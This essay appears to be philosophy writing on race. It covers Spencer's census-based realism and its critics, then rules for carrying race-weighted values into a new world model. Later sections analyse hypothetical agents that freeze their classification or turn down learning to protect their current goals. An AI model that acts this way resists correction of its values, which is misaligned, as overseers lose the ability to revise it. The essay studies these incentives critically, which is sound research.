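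Hardimon defines minimal races by both ancestry and appearance, so Zack's argument by elimination does not rule them out. But the appearance requirement excludes some groups that governments count as races. In *A More Radical Solution to the Race Problem*, Spencer (2019) points out that Micronesians and Polynesians look on average rather like East Asians, while Melanesians look more like sub-Saharan Africans. The US government counts all three as Pacific Islanders. Hardimon could reply that Pacific Islanders are not a race, as he already says of Latinos, but then his theory would not explain what the government's categories have in common.

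### Spencer's argument from the census

Quayshawn Spencer begins with those categories. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the US president's office, decides which races federal agencies must use in their statistics, including the census. Spencer (2014), in *A Radical Solution to the Race Problem*, argues as follows:

1. The census categories are the most widely used racial classification in the United States, and Americans who use them defer to the OMB about what "race" means.
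2. The OMB uses "race" as the name of a set of five groups: black people, white people, Asians, American Indians and Pacific Islanders.
3. This set is the same as the set of five populations that geneticists find at K = 5.
4. Those five populations are biologically real.
5. So "race", as Americans use it, names something biologically real.

Spencer considers the census categories the national standard because they also appear on college, job and mortgage applications. He treats "race" as a name because Americans largely agree about who belongs to each group but not about why. In a survey of 449 adults, about half rejected each of three criteria for classifying people as black or white: ancestry, appearance and social relations. If there is no shared definition, he argues, the word's meaning is just the groups it picks out. In the same way, "Snoop Dogg" refers to Calvin Broadus, whatever anyone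 believes about him. This lets Spencer avoid the mismatch argument, since false beliefs about races would not stop the name from referring to them.

To show that the US categories and the genetic populations are the same, he compares the ethnic groups in each. He scores the overlap by dividing the number of ethnic groups in both by the number in at least one. For example, if 12 groups are in both and 9 are in only one, the score is 12/21, or 0.571.

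| US category | Population at K = 5 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Black | African | 1.0 |
| American Indian | Native American | 1.0 |
| Pacific Islander | Oceanian | 1.0 |
| Asian | East Asian | 0.692 |
| White | Caucasian | 0.571 |

The last two scores are lower because the census counts South Asians as Asian, while at K = 5 they belong with Europeans and Middle Easterners in the cluster that Spencer calls Caucasian. He considers the overlap high enough to conclude that Americans and geneticists are talking about the same groups. But his score counts ethnic groups, not people, and about a quarter of the world's people live in South Asia.

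Spencer later accepted that, on his theory, South Asians without other ancestry are white and the OMB is wrong to list them as Asian. He compares the OMB's mistake to that of a biologist who names a species after a specimen that turns out not to belong to it. Such mistakes are possible, but this one is awkward for a theory on which "race" means whatever the OMB intends it to mean.

He also cites studies in which geneticists predicted people's answers to race questions from their DNA. Using only the population that accounted for most of a person's ancestry, they correctly predicted the answers of 93.7% of 1,880 Americans in one study, 99.8% of 2,658 in another and 99.3% of 485 in a third. The second figure leaves out Hispanic and Asian participants, and the third leaves out Hispanic participants, because the researchers had not asked them the OMB's question. The studies therefore show a close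 match for people whose classification is fairly uncontroversial, but provide much less evidence about people whose genetic and OMB classifications are most likely to differ.

### Whether the groups are the same

In *Against a Radical Solution to the Race Problem* (2024), the philosopher Fabio Bacchini argues that people who agree about who belongs to a race don't necessarily mean the same thing by its name. Bacchini gives the example of people arguing about the just use of a new biotechnology. Everyone agrees that only one group should use it, but some think the group deserves it, some think others would do harm with it, and some despise the group and don't mind exposing it to danger. They agree about every case, but they plainly don't mean the same thing by "just". Americans might likewise agree about who is black while meaning different things by the word.

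Winsberg, in *Putting Races on the Ontological Map*, argues that two groups can have the same members without being the same kind of group. Suppose Donald Trump's favourite birds are red grouse with an even number of feathers, and he has all other red grouse killed. His favourite birds and the red grouse are now the same birds, but "Trump's favourite bird" is still not a biological species.

He then tests whether "American Indian" works as a name for a genetic population. The OMB's 1997 standard defined an American Indian as someone who descends from the original peoples of the Americas and "maintains tribal affiliation or community attachment". Under this definition, someone could stop being an American Indian by leaving the community, which would be impossible if the term simply named a genetic population, because leaving doesn't change a person's DNA.

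Spencer replies that the OMB's definitions only help people find the right groups and do not give the meanings of its race terms. In 1997 the OMB defined a white person as someone with origins in the original peoples of Europe, the Middle East or North Africa. Read literally, this would make Chinese people, Navajos and Papuans white, because their ancestors passed through the Middle East after leaving Africa. The example shows that the definitions are loose, but a loose definition need not refer to a genetic population. The OMB may have wanted a partly social category.

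The OMB's standard states that the categories "should not be interpreted as being primarily biological or genetic in reference". Jackson (2022), in *The Perils of Polysemy*, argues that Spencer has merged three settings in which people use racial terms for different purposes: genetic research, government and everyday conversation. Spencer's main evidence that the OMB intended its categories to be biological is that officials refused to add a "mixed race" category partly because it would be too varied for health research. But the OMB also needed its data for enforcing civil rights law, and in 2000 it told agencies that, for this purpose, they should count anyone who chose white and one minority race as a member of the minority. That rule helps identify people whom others might discriminate against, but it would be a poor way to measure ancestry.

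### From one meaning to several

In 2019 Spencer gave up the claim that "race" has a single national meaning in the United States. He had noticed that political pollsters routinely list Hispanics as a race, and that Hispanics are not a biological population. He now defends what he calls radical racial pluralism, the view that "race" means different things in different settings, so a theory of race that is true for one meaning may be false for another. The OMB's meaning is still biological, but it is one of several that ordinary Americans use.

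Spencer's example is a Melanesian American. Police officers judge people by how they look, so they would class her as Black. A college that uses the OMB's categories would class her as a Pacific Islander because of her ancestry. Spencer concludes that an argument about racial profiling should use the meaning of race based on looks, and an argument about college admissions should use the one based on ancestry.

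This answers part of Jackson's criticism, since Spencer no longer has to say that the police and geneticists mean the same thing by "Black". But the two settings overlap more than the example suggests. If an employer turns the Melanesian American away because he thinks she is Black, US law treats this as racial discrimination even though he is wrong about her ancestry. The government collects racial statistics largely to detect discrimination, so the meaning based on looks matters for the OMB's own work.

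Bacchini points out that pluralism also makes Spencer's conclusion less radical. Spencer now claims that race is biologically real in one of the senses Americans use, and leaves open whether it is real in the others.

### The new categories of 2024

In March 2024 the OMB replaced its five races and separate question about Hispanic ethnicity with a single question offering seven categories. It added "Middle Eastern or North African", whose members it had previously counted as white, and made "Hispanic or Latino" one of the seven. Winsberg had foreseen the difficulty that if "race" means whatever the OMB says it means, race would stop being biologically real if the OMB changed its categories and they no longer matched the genetic clusters.

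Bacchini considers whether Spencer could replace K = 5 with K = 7. This looks unlikely to work, because Spencer denies that Hispanics are a biological population. Spencer might say that the new list includes them as an ethnicity and not a race, since the question asks about "race and/or ethnicity". That would leave six races, one of them Middle Eastern or North African. But when Rosenberg and colleagues ran STRUCTURE with K = 6, the extra cluster was either the Kalash or a division among Native Americans.

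Spencer could instead say that "race" still names the original five populations. The OMB would then be using the word for something else. Bacchini objects that it would make no sense to ask whether the new list captures race better than the old one, although the OMB changed the list in order to capture race better. A person who chose "Black" both before and after the revision would also be giving two different kinds of answer.

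The revision also casts doubt on the first premise, that Americans defer to the OMB. In the 2020 census about 50 million people chose "some other race", making it the second-largest response, and officials proposed new categories partly because so many people did not see themselves in the old ones. Haslanger and Glasgow infer that the OMB follows ordinary usage, not the reverse. Spencer has some evidence for deference. In 2000, 53% of Hispanic Americans chose "White" on the census, but in a 2002 survey that offered "Hispanic" or "Latino" as a race, 56% chose one of those instead. But people may only be choosing from the options on a form, so these results do not show that they defer to the form about what "race" means.

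The March 2024 revision weakens the link between the five populations and what Americans now call race, but it doesn't affect whether those populations exist as genetic clusters. It would also create a practical problem for an agent that weighted people by census category. The agent might have to change the weight it gave a Lebanese American without having learned anything new about her.

### Whether the five populations are biologically real

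Spencer counts a group as biologically real if biologists have good reason to use it in explaining something. He argues that the five populations meet this standard because geneticists need them to explain the small jumps in genetic difference at geographic barriers. He grants that they are not subspecies and do not differ much genetically, but he still considers them real, just as element 117 is a real element even though it is unimportant in chemistry and too unstable to be of much use.

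Winsberg replies that geneticists may learn a great deal by dividing humanity into populations even if no particular population, such as the Caucasian one, helps them explain anything new. He also argues that the populations are not purely biological, because slavery, segregation, laws against intermarriage and solidarity within groups have kept them distinct in North America. Spencer accepts this history and concludes that race is both socially constructed and biologically real. That seems reasonable, since dog breeds are biological groups even though they exist only because breeders keep them apart.

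The choice of five populations is harder to defend. When Sarah Tishkoff and colleagues added many African ethnic groups to the usual sample, K = 5 produced three African clusters, one for Europeans and their genetic neighbours, and one for everyone else. Spencer says this study sampled Africa too heavily, because 65% of its ethnic groups were African, compared with 30% of the world's. He also notes that the usual five clusters reappeared in a study that added hundreds of African Americans, Latin Americans of mixed descent and others. But Bacchini thinks there is no correct way to sample humanity in general. Africans are genetically more diverse than other people, which could justify sampling them more heavily. He concludes that either every division the program can produce is biologically real or none is, and that five has no special status in either case.

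Jackson reports that earlier writers disagreed on the number of races, counting anywhere from one to sixty. Spencer names the five-part division after Johann Friedrich Blumenbach, an eighteenth-century anthropologist, but Blumenbach himself called such divisions arbitrary and invited readers to compare his with ten others.

Kalewold's objection applies to both Spencer and Hardimon. He argues that their races are "gerrymandered", meaning that they can be defined precisely but explain very little. He compares them to the class of things within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, an example he takes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If an item for sale belongs to this class, you can predict that its price is in euros, but its being in France explains that better. Similarly, sickle-cell disease and lactose intolerance vary between populations within a race, and some populations of different races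 have them in common. A doctor could better explain who has them by looking at those smaller populations.

Kalewold's argument leaves the races some explanatory role, since they account for the clusters at K = 5. It gives biologists a good reason to use other groups, but it does not show that the five populations do not exist. An agent that weights people by race could still use these populations, because a group can have definite members even if it explains very little.

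### Ability and worth

Spencer insists that his theory does not imply that races differ in intelligence, beauty or morality. It does not rule out such differences either. The clusters come mostly from parts of the genome with no known function, so finding them reveals nothing about which traits people have. Spencer says that establishing a difference would take separate evidence that functional alleles also differ in frequency between the groups, and by enough to affect a trait people care about. Biological realism alone therefore does not support extrinsic racism.

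The best-known dispute over such differences concerns intelligence tests. In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen argued that genes probably contributed to the gap in average scores between black and white Americans, partly because they strongly influence differences in scores within each group. Lewontin replied with an example about seeds. If someone plants two handfuls from the same varied bag, one in uniformly rich soil and the other in uniformly poor soil, all the differences in height within each plot are genetic, but the difference in average height between the plots comes entirely from the soil. The example shows that genetic influence within groups is not enough to establish a genetic difference between them. It does not prove that the gap in test scores is environmental, although black and white Americans have not grown up in the same conditions.

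Evidence that races differ in average ability would not show that one race's welfare matters more, unless equal worth depended on equal ability. Edwards and Smajdor both reject the view that it does.

### What ancient DNA adds

Edge and Rosenberg expected small differences between groups on the assumption that natural selection had not acted on the trait. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, give reason to doubt that assumption for many traits. They analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from West Eurasia, a region that includes Europe and the Middle East. According to the Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*, 10,016 of the ancient sequences were new, and the team also used 6,438 modern ones.

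An allele can become more common without being useful, for example because farmers who carried it moved into the region. To detect selection, Akbari and colleagues therefore looked for alleles whose frequency kept moving in the same direction over time, beyond what migration and changes in population structure would explain. They found such selection to be pervasive. A 2024 version of the study reported that blood group B had risen from almost nothing to about 8% in 6,000 years. It also reported that selection had favoured alleles that researchers now associate with lighter skin, a lower risk of schizophrenia and higher scores on intelligence tests. The team cautioned that these associations come from modern industrial societies, so it is unclear what the alleles did for people thousands of years ago.

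These findings come from comparing West Eurasians with earlier West Eurasians, so they do not show whether the same alleles rose more, less or equally elsewhere. David Reich, who led the research with Ali Akbari, asks in Whalen's *10000 years of human evolution reveals natural selection is accelerating* how far similar patterns will appear in East Asia, East Africa and the Americas.

In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) tested 7,244 people from Europe, East Asia, South Asia, Africa and the Americas. They found 31 clear signals of selection and report that much of the signal was shared across regions. We would expect this if changes such as the spread of farming put similar pressures on people in different places. But their study has fewer than half as many people, spread over five regions, so it is less able to detect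 weak selection.

Comparing groups by adding up alleles associated with test scores would not show whether the groups differ in inherited ability. Researchers have found most of those alleles by studying people of European ancestry, and the totals predict traits much less accurately in other populations. Some of the associations also reflect family circumstances instead of a direct effect of the allele. The totals could therefore differ between two groups even if the groups had the same inherited ability.

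## Rules for carrying a value into a new world model

An agent that has weighted people by race and then changes its mind about what races are, or whether there are any, needs a way to get from its old utility function to one it can use. It might follow any of five rules:

1. Drop the value, because the thing it mentioned does not exist.
2. Rescue the value by attaching it to whatever the old thing turned out to be.
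3. Map each state of the new model to the states of the old one that predict the same observations, and value it accordingly.
4. Rewind to the feelings that came before a mistaken theory, and work out afresh what they favour.
5. Freeze the old classification and go on valuing people by it, whatever else the new model contains.

Two agents with the same old values and the same new beliefs can end up wanting different things if they follow different rules.

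### Dropping a value or rescuing it

An agent can drop a value in more than one way. The formula for U multiplies each person's welfare by a weight for race. If an agent deletes only the weight, U becomes the sum of everyone's welfare, and the agent counts everyone equally. If it deletes the whole product, it no longer cares about anyone's welfare. Both deletions remove race, and genetics does not settle which one is correct.

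In *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on the website Arbital, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against dropping values too readily. He imagines people who value warmth for its own sake, so they want the world to be warm and not just to feel warm. Scientists then prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Someone might despair and say that there is no heat, only particles bumping into each other. Yudkowsky replies that the scientists discovered only that heat is not a basic ingredient of the universe. Whether something must be a basic ingredient to be worth wanting is a question about values, and he sees no reason to think it must. Warmth was always the motion of particles, and the world is as warm as it was before the discovery.

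He concedes that consistency does not require this answer. A person who no longer cares about warmth has consistent preferences, and so does a person who values moving particles. He argues, to people who are still confused, that a utility function that is zero everywhere would be a strange way to resolve the confusion. He suggests asking what you would have valued if you had always known the truth and nobody had told you to panic about it.

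Heat is an easy case because it has a single successor in physics. Yudkowsky also considers people who valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and the heat of fireplaces as one thing. After learning how little the two have in common, they might go on valuing both or feel differently about one of them. Race is more like this. The word has covered people's looks, their descent and how others treat them, and these can fail to match, as they did for Joe, the white-skinned boy whom officials in North Carolina classed as coloured. An agent that wants to rescue its weights has to decide which of the three to attach them to. Constructionists and biological realists will recommend different successors, while an eliminativist may think that none is close enough.

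### Matching two models by their predictions

De Blanc wanted a procedure that would choose the successor automatically. His agent has an old model, O₀, and a new one, O₁, each with a finite list of states, and its utility function U covers only the states of O₀. He looks for a map φ (phi) that takes each state of O₁ to a state of O₀ or, where no single state fits, to several states with a probability for each. The value of a new state s is then the average value of the old states t that it maps to:

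U₁(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) × U(t)

A good map should let either model stand in for the other. Suppose we take a state of the new model, translate it into the old one, use the old model to predict the result of some action, and translate that result back with a second map, φ⁻¹. We should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The same should be true in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about what the agent will see. The best pair of maps is the one that makes this total as small as possible:

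Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

Here Tˣ is a model's table of the chances of moving from each state to each other state after action x, and A is its table of what the agent would see in each state. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts events that follow another, and it is zero when the two sets are the same. Renaming the states does not change the total, because their names do not appear in it.

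De Blanc tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. A program started from random mappings between the old and new locations and improved them step by step. In the best of ten runs, the ends of the new corridor matched the ends of the old one, and the second and fourth new locations matched the second and third old ones. The new middle location matched the old second and third locations about equally (with weights of 0.503 and 0.496). The agent should therefore still go to the right end, as most people would expect. If it had instead valued the four old locations at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new middle one would be worth about 1.5.

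He calls the method ad hoc and notes that it would take too much computation for large models. A person's model of the world is far larger than a model of a corridor, so nobody could apply the method to a real change of mind about race. A small invented case shows how the method would treat one.

### Three races and five mixtures

Suppose the people of an island believe in three races, Northern, Middle and Southern, and an agent there gives these races weights of 3, 2 and 1. Geneticists then find that the islanders descend from two source populations, in five common mixtures. The agent's new model contains these mixtures and no races.

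To keep the example short, we can ignore actions and compare the two models only by how well they predict what neighbours call a person. In the old model, neighbours always call people by their race. In the new model, what they call someone depends on the mixture:

| Northern ancestry | What neighbours call the person | Weight after mapping |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Northern | 3 |
| 75% | Northern or Middle, equally often | 2.5 |
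| 50% | Middle | 2 |
| 25% | Middle or Southern, equally often | 1.5 |
| 0% | Southern | 1 |

The old model can predict these labels perfectly only if φ divides each mixture among the races in the same proportions as the neighbours do. Someone with 75% northern ancestry therefore counts as half Northern and half Middle, and gets a weight of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a similar map, a linear ontology translation, which calculates the features in one model as weighted sums of the features in another. If such a translation exists, any value that is a weighted sum of the old features carries over. The island's map has this form because it calculates the chance of each label from a person's mixture.

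The agent no longer believes in races, but its weights are almost unchanged because the old labels still predict something it observes, and the method depends only on that. The result therefore varies with how local people use the labels. If the agent moved to an island where people call anyone with any southern ancestry Southern, the same calculation would reduce the weight it gives a woman with 75% northern ancestry from 2.5 to 1.

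A more serious problem is that the method can preserve a value that the agent's discovery should have undermined. In a town that holds witch trials, the word "witch" predicts whom the neighbours will shun and the court will hang. If an agent that hated witches stopped believing in magic and used this method to translate its hatred, it would go on hating the women the court had convicted. Most people would say that what it learned should have ended its hatred.

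### Concepts that are sure to translate

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when an agent can be certain that its concept will translate into someone else's model. They assume that both models make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and that each model fully explains how those parts are connected. They prove that the concept is then sure to translate if it meets two conditions, and that no other concept has this guarantee:

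- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out the value of the concept.
- Mediation: once we know that value, one part gives us no further information about the other.

Temperature nearly meets both conditions in a container of gas at equilibrium. We can measure it from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one portion don't help us predict those of a distant one. Any model that explains why the portions agree must therefore contain the temperature in some form, even without a word for it.

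For race, the two parts could be two halves of a person's genome. Edwards's groups A and B nearly meet the conditions. If each half contains a hundred of his places, either half is almost always enough to identify the group, and once we know the group, knowing one half doesn't help us predict the other. But suppose allele frequencies change evenly along a road, and an agent divides the people who live there into two races. One half of a person's DNA indicates roughly how far along the road she lives, which helps us predict the other half even if we already know her race. The division into races therefore fails the mediation condition, and her position on the road comes closer to meeting it.

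A race on a smooth cline therefore might not translate into every good model, although it may translate into a particular one. Real human variation is somewhere between these two examples.

### Going back to the feeling

Yudkowsky does not want to rescue every value. Suppose someone who loves warmth accepts the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, and decides that this fluid is what makes warmth good. When physicists reject the theory, she could value the closest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity. He thinks she would do better to return to her original liking for warmth and attach it to moving particles.

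Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to divine command theory, the view that an act is good because God wants it. A believer who loses her faith could despair, or she could find the closest thing to a god and obey that. She could also return to the feelings she had before she adopted the theory, such as pity for people in pain, and use them to decide how to act in a world without God. Yudkowsky finds the last option most appealing because her feelings need much less adjustment than the theory, which depended on a factual mistake.

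Rewinding requires something earlier to go back to. He imagines aliens born with the feeling that their Hive Queen knows everything and that her commands are right. If they find that she is not all-knowing, they have no earlier feelings to consult, and might settle for obeying a queen who knows a lot. Not every theory requires rewinding. Alice believes in private property and is troubled to learn that everything she owns is made of atoms, some of which her body constantly exchanges with the air. Her belief did not come from a mistake about atoms, so she can keep it and accept that the boundaries of ownership are slightly vague.

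Yudkowsky leaves open which explicit moral theories we should rescue. We might keep any theory that fits the new world model without an enormous stretch, be sceptical of those that people reached by fragile reasoning, or keep only the feelings that came before all theories. One argument for keeping theories is that some of our best convictions came partly from mistakes. He thinks the Christian belief that God created all souls equal helped to cause opposition to slavery, so an atheist who discarded every conviction with a mistaken origin might have to discard opposition to slavery too. An argument against keeping them is that people are very bad at moral theory, and often seem to choose principles for how strongly those principles express support for a favoured group.

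### Whether racial doctrine is like caloric

Racialism, in Appiah's sense, was arguably a theory about what lay behind visible differences between people, much as caloric was a theory about what lay behind warmth. People then built moral doctrines on it about what each race deserved. Nobody is born believing in racial essences, so there are earlier feelings to return to, such as love of one's family or unease among strangers. Crummell's remark that a race is a family suggests that his loyalty drew on such feelings. Someone who shared that loyalty could go back to caring about her relatives and neighbours, and would find that race is a poor guide to who they are. If she instead valued the closest thing to a racial essence, perhaps an ancestry cluster, she would be like someone who learned that caloric does not exist and switched to valuing electricity rather than going back to warmth.

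But the preference may have come before the doctrine, as Appiah suspects it did for Crummell. If so, returning to the values the person held before adopting the doctrine would not remove the preference. Other values that mention race never relied on essences. Black pride, as Blum describes it, is partly pride in how people responded to mistreatment that really happened. This is closer to Alice's belief in property than to a belief in caloric.

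The comparison therefore fits some values that mention race and not others. One way to separate them is to ask, as Yudkowsky does, what you would have valued if you had always known the truth. A man who avoided a group only because he thought its essence made its members dishonest would probably not have avoided them. A woman whose neighbours persecuted her family for its supposed race would probably still have felt loyal to others in the same position. The question is less helpful for someone who grew up in a segregated town and learned to fear the people on the other side of town before she had any theory about them. Knowing more genetics might not have changed that fear, so if she should give it up, the reason must be moral.

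### Freezing the old classification

An agent can also prepare for an ontological crisis by storing its present method of sorting people and defining its weights by that method. "Race A" will then always mean the people the stored method puts in race A, so the agent can learn any amount of genetics without changing its values.

Many researchers expect capable agents to protect their goals in some way like this. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) mentions that preserving final goals is often suggested to be useful to agents with almost any goal. The usual reason is that an agent is more likely to get what it wants if its future self still wants it.

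In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) showed that whether an agent that can rewrite its own utility function keeps acting on the original depends on how it judges its future. Hedonistic agents judge each future moment by the utility function they will have then, so their best plan is to adopt one that gives everything the highest score. Ignorant agents use their present utility function but don't foresee that rewriting it would change how they act, so they are indifferent to rewriting it and may do so by accident. Realistic agents use their present utility function and do foresee the effects of rewriting it. They proved that if a realistic agent starts with the best possible plan, any changes it makes to itself will leave its later actions just as good by its original utility function.

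One example is a chess program that discovers a bug that lets it permanently set its utility to 1. A hedonistic program would use the bug, but a realistic one would not, because it predicts that it would then stop trying to win at chess, which is its current goal.

Suppose a realistic agent gives weight 2 to the welfare of race A and weight 1 to that of race B. It expects to hand out 100 doses of medicine, each time choosing between a patient of race A and one of race B, and each dose will raise the recipient's welfare by 10. If it keeps its weights, it will give every dose to race A and score 100 × 20 = 2,000. It suspects that a course in population genetics would persuade it to drop the weights and choose by tossing a coin. About half the doses would then go to race B, for a score of 50 × 20 + 50 × 10 = 1,500 by its present weights. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that the course would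 persuade it, taking the course lowers its expected score by 0.4 × 500 = 200.

The agent could avoid this loss by refusing the course, but it might need the genetics to treat its patients. If it freezes its classification first, it can learn the genetics without the loss. Everitt and colleagues describe a related danger for machines designed to learn their values over time. If learning would change a realistic machine's utility function, the machine will have an incentive to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

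The agent has this reason to freeze only before it changes its mind. Once it believes that nobody has a race, its old utility function is undefined and no longer ranks keeping the classification above losing it. The agent's motive to freeze is therefore strongest when it knows least about whether the classification makes sense.

Freezing also preserves ordinary mistakes. The agent wanted to favour members of race A, not whoever its stored method assigns to race A, so it would have wanted to know if it had put Ada in the wrong race. It could try to block changes to its ontology while still allowing corrections, but the two are hard to tell apart. When Spencer concludes that South Asians are white, he may be correcting a mistake about who belongs to a race or changing what a race is.

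### Reasons not to freeze

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. An agent that abandons a goal becomes worse at achieving it, but they argue that this is not a failure to take the means to its ends, because the goal, once abandoned, is no longer the agent's own. This seems right as a claim about what counts as irrational. The incentive in the example of the 100 doses remains, however, because the agent decides whether to freeze while it still has its old weights, and freezing scores higher by those weights.

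London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, give a positive reason for agents to keep their values open to revision. They describe an arborist and a baker who both want the same rare orange. At first, each sees only two choices, dividing the orange or fighting over it. Then they work out that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both get what they want.

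They prove a general result for an agent that divides an option into two more specific versions, worth u₁ and u₂. Before making the distinction, the agent would have got the first version with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. Afterwards it can choose the better one, and as long as it thinks the two might differ in value:

E[max(u₁, u₂)] > E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂]

E stands for the average over everything the agent thinks it might discover. Suppose an agent values a scholarship for members of race A at 10. On reflection, it distinguishes a scholarship for people who have suffered discrimination from one for people with a certain ancestry, and finds that it values the first at 16 and the second at 4. If the original scholarship was equally likely to turn out to be either kind, its value was the average, 10. The agent can now choose the version worth 16, an option it would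 have missed if it had frozen its classification.

The result depends on London and Mohseni's refinement reflection principle, under which an agent's present valuation equals the average valuation it expects to have after reflecting. An agent that expects reflection to make it care less about favouring race A violates this principle, and it also has the most reason to freeze. London and Mohseni also say they model how an agent makes its existing commitments more precise, not how its preferences are transformed. Separating race into looks, descent and treatment fits that description, but concluding that there are no races does not, because it removes the category instead of dividing it.

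## What an agent that favours or disfavours a race would do under each view

Suppose an agent gives the welfare of race A a weight of 1 and the welfare of race B a weight of 0.2, and has not frozen its classification. It must decide how to treat Ada, Ben and Cara. Ada clearly belongs to race A and Ben to race B, but Cara is harder to place. A clustering program gives her a share of 0.6 in the cluster that matches race A and 0.4 in the one that matches race B. People in her country call her a B, but people across the border would call her an A.

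A dose of medicine would raise the welfare of whoever took it by 10. Giving it to Ada adds 10 to the agent's utility and giving it to Ben adds 2, so the agent would rather treat Ada than treat four people like Ben. How much it values treating Cara depends on what it thinks races are. If it comes to doubt that races exist, how much it values treating Ada and Ben might change too.

### When race is only a sign of something else

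Two agents could have these weights for different reasons. An extrinsic agent might give honest people a weight of 1 and dishonest people a weight of 0, and believe that everyone in race A is honest but only one in five members of race B is. Until it knows more about Ben, it gives him an expected weight of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. An intrinsic agent gives him 0.2 only because he belongs to race B.

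The two agents differ once Ben returns a lost wallet. If honest people return wallets 90% of the time and dishonest people 10% of the time, the extrinsic agent should now think Ben is honest with probability 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69, and the weight it gives him rises to match. The intrinsic agent still gives him a weight of 0.2.

The extrinsic agent can't learn how many people are honest from any of the three views about race. If it becomes an eliminativist, it can no longer use a racial essence to explain why Ada would be honest. That should make it less confident in its prediction, but it could keep the prediction by treating skin colour or a surname as the sign of honesty. Data on how many people are honest would do more to change its behaviour. If it finds that 70% of the people it called As and 70% of the people it called Bs are honest, it will give Ada and Ben the same weight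 of 0.7 and no longer prefer one to the other, whether or not races exist.

Constructionism suggests that any differences the data do show have social causes. Suppose the agent values education instead of honesty, and members of race B are less educated because their schools are worse. The agent could go on using race as a sign of education, but it could also improve the schools, which would have seemed pointless while it thought the difference was inborn. Moving Cara across the border doesn't change the weight an extrinsic agent gives her, because she is as honest or as educated on one side as on the other.

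Biological realism changes even less, because the agent would still need separate evidence about honesty.

### If there are no races

The intrinsic agent has a bigger problem because, once it believes that nobody has a race, its rule doesn't assign a weight to Ada, Ben or Cara. It then needs a default weight for people without a race. A default of 1 would make it impartial, but with a default of 0 it would care about nobody and would not treat Ada even if the medicine were free.

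Few people are certain about the metaphysics of race, though, and the choice of default has a less obvious effect on an agent with doubts. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 99% chance that there are no races and a 1% chance that Ada and Ben belong to races A and B after all. It can find each person's expected weight by averaging over the two possibilities. With a default of 1, Ben's expected weight is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.992. The same calculation for other defaults gives:

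| Default weight | Ada's expected weight | Ben's expected weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.992 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.101 | 1.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.0199 | 0.0119 | 1.67 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 5 |

With a default of 1, the agent still treats Ada first if everything else is equal, but it treats Ben first if the medicine would help him even 1% more. With a default of 0, its choices between patients depend entirely on the 1% chance that races exist, so it keeps the old ratio of 5 to 1, and would keep it even if the chance were one in a million. It therefore makes the same choices between Ada and Ben as it did before it changed its mind about race.

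The change would affect the agent's behaviour if it had other goals. Suppose it also wants to save money, and counts the price of a dose as a loss of 0.5. It used to buy the dose for Ada, gaining 10. Now it expects to gain only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, which is less than 0.5, so it keeps the money. With a default of 0, the agent therefore does very little for anybody, and still distributes its help as unequally as before.

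Philosophers discuss a similar argument about moral nihilism, the view that nothing is better or worse than anything else. If nihilism is true, it doesn't matter what we choose, so only the possibility that it is false can give us a reason to choose one thing over another. On this argument, someone who thinks nihilism is probably true should still act as if it were false.

That argument has some force because nihilism implies that no choice is better than any other. Eliminativism about race implies that Ada and Ben have no races, but it leaves open whether it matters that they are ill. The agent added the assumption that people without a race are worth nothing, and this assumption stops its new belief from affecting its choices between patients.

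The agent can't avoid the problem by leaving the weight undefined. We can't calculate an average when a term is missing, so even an agent that was 99% sure that races exist couldn't compare Ada with Ben, because of the other 1%. It would need to choose a default before it could act. A programmer who filled in the missing weights with zeros, as people often do with missing data, would make the worst choice without noticing.

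People have some protection against a default of 0, because they can't rewrite their own emotions. As Arbital points out, someone talked into an ideal of not caring still has their old feelings and may "snap out of it". Unfortunately, old feelings also persist in people who adopt a default of 1. They may sincerely believe that everyone counts equally while their old favouritism still affects whom they trust or hire.

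### If societies make races

If races are social groups, Ada and Ben keep their old weights, since everyone they meet agrees on how to classify each of them. Cara's weight depends on where she is. On Ásta's account, in which other people confer a person's race, her weight is 0.2 at home and 1 across the border.

Suppose Cara's welfare is 50. At home she contributes 0.2 × 50 = 10 to the agent's utility, and across the border she would contribute 50. The agent can therefore gain 40 by buying her a train ticket, even if moving doesn't change her welfare. To gain as much by helping her at home, it would have to raise her welfare by 200, the equivalent of twenty doses of medicine. It would move her even if living abroad reduced her welfare from 50 to 15, because her contribution would still rise from 10 to 15.

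The incentive is reversed for people who are suffering. If Ada is in such pain that her welfare is −50, she takes 50 off the agent's total as an A but would take off only 10 as a B. Reclassifying her would raise the total by 40, while a painkiller that raised her welfare by 30 would raise it by only 30. So an agent that favours race A may prefer reclassifying the race's unhappiest members to relieving their pain.

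A headteacher whose pay depends on the pass rate has a similar incentive to lower the pass mark. Few people who favour a race would think they had got what they wanted if officials merely changed some labels. They would probably object that Cara wasn't really an A, which suggests that they had her looks or descent in mind, not her social status.

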